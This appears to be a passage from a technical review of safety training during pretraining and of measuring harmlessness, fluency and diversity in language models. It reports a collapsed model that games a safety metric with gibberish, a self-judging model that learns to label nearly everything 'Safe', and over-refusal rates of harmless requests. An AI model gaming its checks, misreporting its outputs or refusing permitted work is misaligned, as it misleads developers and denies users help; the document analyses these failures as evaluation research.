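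| Filtered likelihood, rollout or rewrite | 49.0 | 51.8 | 85.0 |
| Online DPO, original and 1 rollout | 55.7 | 84.7 | 82.5 |
| Online DPO, 16 rollouts | 71.1 | 72.0 | 88.9 |
| Online DPO, original and 16 rollouts | 73.6 | 77.7 | 91.1 |

The second version has the highest safety score but is useless. At each step, the model wrote one continuation and then trained on it as if it were a good example. It ended up producing meaningless sequences of words or symbols. Its average on the standard tests fell to 29.5, below the score of about 32 expected from random guessing.

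Nothing in this version rewarded safety. A model that trains on unselected samples of its own text drifts at random, and here there was no corpus text, judge or KL penalty to correct the drift. The model produced meaningless strings, which passed the safety test because they contained nothing offensive, so a developer choosing a model by its safety score would have picked this one.

Among the versions that worked, online DPO with a single rollout was less safe than training on rewrites, which needs no judge. Most of online DPO's advantage came with 16 rollouts. Tan and colleagues report that more rollouts generally helped, but safety improved unevenly, with scores of 82.5, 86.2, 85.2, 85.4 and 91.1 for 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 rollouts. Going from 8 to 16 rollouts raised the factuality score only from 56.9 to 57.6.

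### Results from scratch

A separate experiment trained 1.4-billion-parameter models from random parameters for 21,000 steps. It used likelihood or reward-filtered likelihood, with at most one rollout per prefix, so it did not test online DPO. Quality is again the win rate against the finished base model.

| Training | Quality, ordinary | Quality, unsafe | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 1.3 | 2.4 | 85.2 |
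| Rewrites | 1.6 | 2.4 | 96.7 |
| Better of original and rewrite | 5.3 | 25.8 | 96.4 |
| Better of rollout and rewrite | 32.4 | 12.1 | 97.5 |

Rewriting the corpus accounts for 11.5 points of the 12.3-point gain in safety, but it barely changed quality. The judge and the rollouts mainly improved the writing. A developer who only wants safety could get most of the benefit by rewriting unsafe passages once and then pretraining as usual. The last model wrote far better than the others, but it still lost about two-thirds of its comparisons with the finished base model.

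Oddly, the model in the first row almost never wins on quality but scores 85.2 for safety, while the much better base model scores 76.9. Differences in training data probably don't explain this, because the weaker model was trained on RedPajama, the less filtered corpus, and training the base model on RedPajama made it slightly less safe. However, the base model may originally have been trained on yet another corpus.

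A more likely explanation is that the weak model often cannot follow an offensive prefix well enough to continue it with a fitting threat or slur. The 8-billion-parameter base model is consistent with this, since it is more capable and has a safety score of only 71.0. A comparison of three models from different training runs cannot prove this explanation, but the collapsed model shows how far incoherence alone can raise the score.

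Safety scores are therefore easiest to compare between models that write about equally well. The first two models trained from scratch do, so rewriting probably caused the gain from 85.2 to 96.7. The last model's extra 0.8 points came with a large rise in quality, so incoherence does not explain them, but a difference that small could be chance.

### What anchors the model

A model trained from random parameters has no finished base model to serve as the reference for a KL penalty, and its own starting point would be a poor substitute. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, an untrained network gives every next token a probability of about 1 in 50,000, so its entropy is 10.8 nats per token. A model that writes English with an entropy of 2.3 nats per token has a KL divergence from the untrained network of 8.5 nats per token, or about 1,090 nats over a 128-token suffix. With β at 0.1, the penalty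 for writing English would be 109, while the judge's scores range from 0 to 1.

In the experiment from scratch, originals and rewrites replace the base model as the anchor. Reward-filtered likelihood minimises the forward KL divergence from the distribution of winning candidates. When rewrites usually win, that distribution is close to a fixed, cleaned corpus. The anchor weakens later in training, as rollouts win more often and the model's own recent writing makes up more of the target. If rollouts won 80% of the time, a fifth of the training text would come from outside the model.

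In the experiments with online DPO, the reference model can act as the anchor, since the base model already exists. How firmly it holds depends on β and on whether it stays fixed, and Tan and colleagues report neither. Lanchantin and colleagues, whose recipe they cite, tried both a fixed reference model and one that they periodically replaced with the current model. Each replacement loosens the anchor. If training reached its target every time, the target after n rounds would be

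π0(x) exp(n r(x)/β) / Z,

which is the target for a coefficient of β/n. Ten rounds at β = 0.1 would be equivalent to a single round at β = 0.01. But a fixed reference model had its own problem. In mathematics, Lanchantin and colleagues found that it made the model's answers more likely to become extremely short.

DPO also matches the KL-regularised target exactly only if the winner of each pair is drawn at random with the probability the formula gives. Tan and colleagues instead pick the winner by the judge's scores. If one text beats another every time, the loss keeps falling, ever more slowly, as the gap between their log ratios grows, and it never reaches a minimum at a finite gap, whatever the value of β. The reference model then slows the trained model's drift but does not limit how far it can go.

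The quality judge also provides some protection, because it marks down gibberish. It cannot protect variety, because it compares only two texts at a time and so cannot detect when the model has begun to give similar answers to every prefix.

### Diversity and compute

Tan and colleagues do not measure how much the model's samples differ from one another. For their "coherence" test, GPT-OSS-120B judges which of two continuations repeats itself less. The quality-trained model won 87.9% of these comparisons, so it repeats itself less within a text. Most of their tests also use greedy generation, which takes the most likely token at every step and so produces only one text per prefix. A model could lose nearly all its variety between samples without any change in these scores.

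Reinforcement learning during pretraining may reduce the entropy of the model's next-token distribution. Lanchantin and colleagues saw a large fall in entropy when training on mathematics with both online DPO and GRPO, and an entropy bonus did not reliably prevent it. The fall was smaller when they trained with a graded reward on general instructions, which resemble web text more closely than mathematics does.

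Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the method is slower than ordinary pretraining, but they don't report the total compute. We can estimate it roughly from the earlier figures of 6N operations per token for training and 2N for inference. Ordinary training on one 128-token suffix takes 768N operations, while writing 16 rollouts of that length takes 4,096N, over five times as much. An 8-billion-parameter judge that reads each rollout and the original once adds about 32 times the ordinary amount. These estimates leave out the prefix, the judge's instructions and any reasoning the judge writes.

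With one rollout and one rewrite, as in the experiment from scratch, the same estimate is about four times the ordinary compute, plus the compute for the rewrite. The rewriter does not change during training, so a developer could prepare the rewrites in advance and reuse them.

Comparing every pair of candidates is especially compute-intensive. Sixteen rollouts make 120 pairs, so the 2,000-step quality run, with 256 prefixes per step, needed about 61 million comparisons. Covering a trillion-token corpus this way would take over 900 billion comparisons. Tan and colleagues tried comparing each rollout only with the original suffix, which needs one comparison per rollout. With 8 rollouts, this lowered quality from 84.3 to 72.1.

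They argue that the extra compute this method needs will matter less in future, because available compute is growing while the supply of new text may run out. For now, the method looks more practical for a short stage at the end of pretraining than for all of it.

### Reinforcement learning for reasoning

Most other work on reinforcement learning in pretraining aims to improve reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) has the model reason about what comes next in the corpus and rewards predictions that agree with the real text. This needs no human labels, but it would not discourage offensive text, since a model that correctly predicted an insult would receive the full reward.

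In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) studied how early a model can learn from its own rollouts. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, much of it mathematics, and applied reinforcement learning to copies saved during pretraining. For the copy saved after only 4 billion tokens, reinforcement learning raised accuracy on grade-school math problems from about 2% to 18%. Some runs that started from copies saved between 4 and 10 billion tokens did not improve, and the reported figures exclude them.

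Their results are also evidence against the fear that reinforcement learning always narrows a model. Applying it directly to the early copies raised the share of problems the model solved at least once in 32 attempts. It lowered that share slightly only when it followed supervised fine-tuning on the same problems.

These findings do not carry over directly to offensive text. Early in pretraining, a model that writes gibberish gets almost every mathematics problem wrong, so it receives hardly any reward to learn from. But the same gibberish scores almost perfectly on safety, so a safety reward at this stage needs to be combined with a quality score.

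### Follow-up work on safety and factuality

Tan and colleagues have since extended their safety experiment by teaching the model to judge its own text. After each continuation, the model writes a short assessment ending in "Safe" or "Unsafe", which it learns to do by imitating the judge. They report that safety rose from 91.1 to 94.6 even without using the assessments. In the paper's appendix, however, the earlier method scores 92.7 with 16 rollouts, which would make the gain about 2 points. When the model wrote eight continuations and kept the one it rated safest, the score reached 98.2.

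The self-assessment also collapsed. As the continuations became safer, nearly all the examples were labeled "Safe", and the model learned to give that label almost regardless of the text. On a test set that was half unsafe, it labeled fewer than 10% of the texts unsafe. Training the assessments only on pairs with one safe and one unsafe text fixed this and raised accuracy to about 86%.

For factuality, *PretrainRL* (2026) also uses DPO during pretraining, with a true statement as the chosen text and a sampled false one as the rejected text. It avoids reinforcement learning with a checker on the grounds that a corpus contains too many facts for that to be efficient. Such pairs could in principle counter misconceptions as well as made-up claims, if the statements marked as true come from a more accurate source than the web text from which the model learned the misconceptions.

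## Measuring harmlessness, fluency and diversity together

Developers need to measure harmlessness, fluency and diversity, and consider the results together. A model that answers every prompt with "Thank you, that was helpful" is inoffensive and grammatical, so it would beat any useful model on the first two measures. Ordinary quality tests can also miss a loss of diversity. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) cites a case in which accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five rounds of testing while output diversity fell by a factor of 6.5.

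### Measures of harmlessness

The average score over many samples shows how much offensive text a typical user will see, but it can hide a few very bad texts. RealToxicityPrompts therefore also reports the worst of 25 continuations of each prompt. That figure depends on variety as well as harm, so training that only makes a model repeat itself can look like a large gain in safety. Suppose two models are each offensive in 4% of their texts. If the first writes 25 independent continuations of a prompt, the chance that at least one is offensive is 1 − 0.96²⁵, or 64%. If the second always gives the same continuation of a given prompt, only 4% of prompts ever lead to an offensive text.

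A developer should also score the texts with a judge that was not used in training, because the training classifier cannot be used to find its own errors. A second classifier may make the same errors if it was trained on similar data, so it is worth having people rate a sample too.

### Measures of fluency

Perplexity measures how predictable a text is under a second model, usually a large base model. Gibberish has a high perplexity, but so does an original metaphor. "Thank you. Thank you. Thank you." has a very low perplexity, because after a few repeats the next word is easy to predict. Counting repeated phrases within each text detects this kind of repetition. Neither measure shows whether a text suits its prompt, so developers also ask people or a language model to compare the text's quality with that of another model's text.

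Model-based judges are less reliable when the texts are about equally good. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 responses to open-ended prompts, then compared the average ratings with scores from perplexity, reward models and language-model judges. All three agreed with the human ratings much less on responses of similar quality and on responses that divided the raters. Part of the drop is statistical, because noise accounts for more of the differences between responses that people rate almost the same. But if a reward model gives equally good replies different scores, training with a small β (a weak KL penalty) will turn those differences into large differences in how often the model produces each reply.

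### Measures of diversity

| Measure | How to compute it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | Average of −log π(x) over the model's own samples | Trivial rewordings and gibberish both raise it |
| Distinct n-grams | Number of different n-word sequences, divided by the number of all such sequences | Falls as texts get longer; paraphrases raise it |
| Self-BLEU | Overlap between each sample's short phrases and those of the other samples, averaged (high means similar) | Ignores similarity of meaning |
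| Semantic distance | 1 minus the average cosine similarity between samples | Different ideas on one topic can look alike |
| Coverage | Share of the known valid answers that appear in k samples | Needs a list of answers; ignores how often each appears |

Cosine similarity compares embeddings, the lists of numbers that a network uses to represent texts. It is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts are unrelated. The Vendi score turns these similarities into an effective number of different texts, so 16 identical samples score 1 and 16 unrelated ones score 16.

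Measures of diversity in wording and in meaning can move in opposite directions. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared stories by a base model with stories by a version trained to reason before answering. The trained model's wording was more varied, with a length-adjusted measure of distinct n-grams rising from 0.23 to 0.80, but its stories were more similar in meaning, with semantic distance falling from 0.54 to 0.20.

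Most of these measures have no natural target, and a model that writes random words would do well on several of them. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, instead compare the model with people. They start from the probability that two independent answers to the same prompt coincide:

C(π) = Σ π(x)².

Two equally likely answers give a C of 0.5, and a 90% to 10% split gives 0.82. The model's C divided by the human C is above 1 if the model's answers vary too little and below 1 if they vary too much. Long texts rarely match exactly, so for them a measure of similarity replaces exact matches.

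They also prove that the two values of C differ by at most the square root of KL(human ‖ model), so a divergence of 0.01 nats limits the difference to 0.1. The bound also holds with the distributions swapped. A very close fit therefore protects variety whichever direction of the divergence training minimises, but the direction matters when the fit is poor.

### Within a text, between samples and between prompts

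Each measure also depends on which texts one compares. Repeated phrases within a single text are the easiest to see. Repetition between samples appears only when someone sends the same prompt many times. *training language models for controlled stochasticity* reports that Qwen3 picks Wednesday about 80% of the time when asked for a random weekday. Repetition between prompts is even easier to overlook. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) mentions the name Elara as typical of stories by Google's Gemma models, but someone who read only one of these stories would notice nothing odd.

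The table compares three invented models on 100 invented prompts. "One-liner" answers every prompt with the same polite sentence. "Repeater" has one suitable reply for each prompt and always gives it. "Varied" chooses among about 20 equally common replies to each prompt.

| Measure (all figures invented) | One-liner | Repeater | Varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive texts | 0% | 3% | 1% |
| Prompts with an offensive text among 25 samples | 0% | 3% | 22% |
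| Perplexity under another model | 4 | 9 | 15 |
| Distinct words within a text | 100% | 88% | 85% |
| Effective number of replies to one prompt | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| Different replies when each prompt is used once | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Comparisons won for quality | 10% | 62% | 58% |

One-liner ranks first on the first four measures, including one meant to measure variety. Repeater looks much safer than Varied on the worst-of-25 test, although it writes three times as many offensive texts. Repeater also scores higher on quality, and the two look equally varied when each prompt is sampled only once. Varied is the best model for most purposes, but only the fifth row shows the difference in variety, and it is the only row where Varied ranks first outright.

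### How much diversity post-training removes

An early study by Robert Kirk and others found that reinforcement learning from human feedback reduced variety in summaries, both among samples for the same prompt and across prompts. Skobelev and colleagues note that the study found no meaningful difference in variety for instruction following. More recent studies measure the same model after each stage of training.

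*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used Tulu 3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, to continue poems. Semantic distance was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after DPO. Karouzos and colleagues sampled versions of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, 16 times per prompt on 15 tasks. The "Think" version learned from two other models' reasoning, and the "Instruct" version from a broader mix of data. The "RL-Zero" models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The table shows the share of the base model's semantic distance that remained after each stage.

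| Model | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, poems | 46% | 24% | – |
| Olmo 3 Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| Olmo 3 RL-Zero | – | – | 93% |

Post-training removed about two-thirds to three-quarters of the measured variety in the first three rows, and most of that loss usually came from supervised fine-tuning. The Instruct figures need some care because Instruct's fine-tuning started from the Think model, not the base model.

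Losing diversity can matter in practice. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) had versions of Llama 3.1 hide in one of seven places from a program that knew their probabilities and searched the most likely place. A perfectly random player's win rate would exceed its loss rate by 71.4 percentage points. This margin was 51.0 for the 70-billion-parameter base model, 6.2 after supervised fine-tuning, and −33.6 after all of Tulu's post-training. In a small poetry contest, human judges also found the base models' poems the most original, but the post-trained models' poems more pleasant.

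Jiang and colleagues studied a broader range of finished models. They drew 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's responses to a request was above 0.8. Responses from different models were also alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82, and two related models produced the same motto word for word. Jiang and colleagues did not compare the models with their base versions, so the study shows that finished models are repetitive but not how much of the repetition came from preference training.

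A re-analysis by Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, casts doubt on how repetitive language models' responses are. It measured the similarity between pairs of responses that answered the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20–32% of them exceeded 0.8. In one of Jiang and colleagues' experiments, 61.2% of all same-prompt pairs exceeded 0.8, so some excess similarity remains, but much of that figure comes from sharing a topic and a style.

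There was also no human comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 80.5% of 750 metaphors for time written by 15 newer models involved a river. People have used that metaphor since antiquity, so they might choose it often too. The researchers tried to collect human answers but suspected that language models had written most of them.

### Preference training and the taste for typical text

DPO roughly halved the remaining variety in Tulu 3 and removed another 23 points in Olmo 3 Instruct. Reinforcement learning with automatic checks reduced variety much less in the RL-Zero models, although it used no KL penalty. But these models had not changed much, as they solved 50–61% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the finished Think model. The loss of variety also depended on the kind of reward. Models rewarded for following instructions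 kept 99% of the base model's variety, while those rewarded for working code kept 88%.

Human raters can add to the loss if they prefer familiar text. Zhang and colleagues call this typicality bias and write the reward as

r(x) = u(x) + α log π0(x),

where u is the text's real usefulness and α is the strength of the bias. Substituting this into the target distribution of KL-regularised reinforcement learning gives

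π\*(x) = π0(x)^(1 + α/β) exp(u(x)/β) / Z.

With the bias, the exponent magnifies the difference in probability between two equally useful replies, which would otherwise keep their base proportions. If α equals β, the exponent is 2, and a reply that was four times as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. If β is a quarter of α, the exponent is 5, and the same reply becomes 1,024 times as likely.

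To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of responses with equal correctness ratings from a public dataset. Raters tended to find the response with the higher base-model likelihood more helpful, and the estimate of α was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on the base model. This is good evidence that raters prefer typical responses, but those responses may also be clearer, and correctness ratings would not capture that difference.

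How much typicality bias affects training is less certain. The estimate of α uses the average log-likelihood per token, whereas the formula uses the total for the whole text. For a 100-token text, the matching α would be a hundredth as large, or about 0.006. If the rewards have the same scale, the exponent is then only 1.06 at β = 0.1, though it reaches 6.7 at β = 0.001. Typicality bias also cannot explain the largest drop in Tulu 3, which came before any training on preferences.

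### Supervised fine-tuning

Fine-tuning by maximum likelihood should reproduce the variety of its examples, whether wide or narrow. Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four small chatbots on human answers to three large opinion surveys. Before fine-tuning, three of them gave matching answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people did. With enough data, all four came close to the human rate. On programming problems, some models began with more variety than people and others with less, and fine-tuning moved both towards the human level.

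The large loss of diversity in Olmo 3 Think therefore probably comes from its examples, which only two related models wrote. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* describes a similar case, where other researchers traced one open model's habit of writing about Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. It also cites a study in which supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and DPO reduced it, so the training stage that reduces diversity most differs between models. A developer who fine-tunes on polite answers should take them from many sources.

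### Decoding settings and prompts

The variety of a model's text depends partly on the sampling temperature. Sampling divides the model's logits by the temperature before converting them to probabilities, so a higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more common. This adds much variety only if the model doesn't favor one token too strongly. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that models asked to choose evenly among options gave the same one in over 94% of calls, and that the gap between logits sometimes exceeded 14 nats. Even at a temperature of 2, a gap of 14 nats leaves one option about 1,100 times as likely as the other.

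Prompts can recover more of the lost diversity. Zhang and colleagues ask a model for five responses with a probability for each, a method they call verbalized sampling. It raised the diversity of the DPO-trained Tulu 3 from 10.8% to about 30%, two-thirds of the base model's level, so much of the variety was still in the model. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes at generation time alone cannot solve the problem, but the only such change they tested was stopping the model from reasoning before it answered.

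Part of the gain from verbalized sampling may come just from asking for a list, since a model can avoid repeating what it has already written. People rated the variety of jokes at 1.83 out of 4 for single requests, 2.93 for plain lists and 3.01 for lists with probabilities. Poems benefited more from the probabilities, with ratings of 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39 in the same order. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that asking for startling metaphors increased semantic distance, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, an increase that could be due to chance.

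### Loss that developers want

A model's answers become less varied when it makes fewer mistakes. To separate this effect from a narrowing of the correct answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity among all answers and then among correct answers only. On instruction-following tasks, 83% of the drop in diversity remained among the correct answers, so most of it was a real narrowing. The figure was 57–64% in mathematics, 38% on one set of programming problems and under 10% on another, where the drop came mostly from the models writing fewer wrong programs.

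The same comparison suits offensive text, with the samples that pass the harmlessness test in place of the correct answers.

Less variety can also come with better writing. Judges preferred stories by the finished Olmo 3 models to the base model's over 97% of the time, although semantic distance had fallen by 63%. A factual question needs only one right answer, but concentrating on a wrong one lowers accuracy. On TruthfulQA, every model was less accurate when its most common answer out of 16 was used than when it answered once. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to models settling on the misconception each question was meant to test.

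### The price in usefulness

A refusal of a harmless request is itself harmless and fluent, but it doesn't help the user. Developers can measure over-refusal by giving a model harmless requests, including some that resemble harmful ones, and calculating the share it declines.

The balance between preventing harmful answers and avoiding needless refusals depends heavily on how common harmful requests are. If they make up one request in 1,000, a method that reduces compliance with them from 40% to 10% prevents 0.3 harmful answers per 1,000 requests. Suppose the method also raises refusals of harmless requests from 17.3% to 33.2%, the two rates that Minder and colleagues measured for SafeLM with different fine-tuning. It then refuses about 159 more harmless requests per 1,000, which a safety score alone would not show. The real number is probably smaller, because test questions are often harder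 to judge than everyday requests. One harmful answer may also matter more than many needless refusals.

Safety methods can also reduce general ability. Benchmark scores fell by 2 to 4 points in *Alignment Pretraining*, and SafeLM had trouble following precise instructions.

Losing variety also reduces the benefit users get from drawing several samples. On school mathematics problems, taking the most common of 16 answers raised the Olmo 3 base model's accuracy by 24 points but the Think model's by only 0.4, partly because the Think model was already at 93%. On the programming test HumanEval, Think solved more problems than Instruct with one attempt (87.7% against 81.2%) but fewer with 16 (95.7% against 98.2%).

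Repetitive output can also make poor training data. Zhang and colleagues had two models write 1,000 mathematics problems each and trained smaller models on them. Training on problems from ordinary prompts lowered the smaller models' average accuracy from 32.8% to 30.6%. Training instead on problems from the best version of verbalized sampling raised it to 37.5%.

### Drawing and reading a trade-off curve

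A single run of each method rarely shows which is better, because one may be safer and the other more varied. A developer can train each method at several values of β, or with several thresholds, and plot harm against diversity. The next table gives invented results for two methods, listing the share of offensive texts and then the effective number of replies to each prompt.

| Invented method | β = 1 | β = 0.3 | β = 0.1 |
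|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2%, 18 replies | 0.5%, 15 replies | 0.1%, 9 replies |
| B | 0.5%, 13 replies | 0.2%, 12 replies | 0.1%, 11 replies |

At β = 1, neither A nor B is clearly better. It is more useful to compare them at the same rate of offensive text, even if their β values differ. At 0.5% offensive text, A is better because it keeps 15 kinds of reply and B keeps 13. At 0.1%, B is better by 11 to 9. Because the curves cross, the choice depends on how much offensive text the developer can accept. The slopes show how much diversity is lost by making the model safer. Going from 0.5% to 0.1% loses six kinds of reply with A and two with B.

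The Pareto frontier consists of the results that no other result beats on both measures. Kruszewski and colleagues plotted one for Lean proofs, using success with one attempt and success within 256 attempts as the two measures. Their models, trained at different values of α, lay along the frontier, but so did models trained by other methods. Many of the methods therefore differ mainly in how they balance the two measures, apart from the low-α model's lead at 256 attempts.

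The frontier consists of straight lines between models. A developer can reach any point on a line by sending each prompt at random to one of the two models at its ends. A new method is therefore an improvement only if it lies beyond the line.

A fair comparison uses the same base model, prompts, number of samples, text length, judge and embedding model for every method. Extra samples raise both coverage and worst-of-k toxicity, and longer texts lower the share of distinct n-grams. Each method also needs a similar amount of tuning and several training runs.

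Evaluators need to choose decoding settings deliberately. Using the same settings for every model isolates the effect of training, while using each model's recommended settings shows what users will get. Karouzos and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 for every model, although the base model's recommended value is 1.0. Zhang and colleagues varied the temperature from 0.4 to 1.4 and compared whole curves of quality against diversity, so their comparison didn't depend on one setting.

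Diversity also depends on how long a model is trained. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* shows that diversity can keep falling after a model reaches 100% accuracy on its training problems. Comparing an early checkpoint of one method with a late checkpoint of another could therefore reverse the result, so the plot should also include checkpoints saved during training.

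The filtered model is also worth adding to any such plot. A developer can sample from it by discarding the base model's unacceptable outputs. If a trained model is far less varied than the filtered model at the same level of harm, it has lost more variety than was needed to satisfy the classifier.
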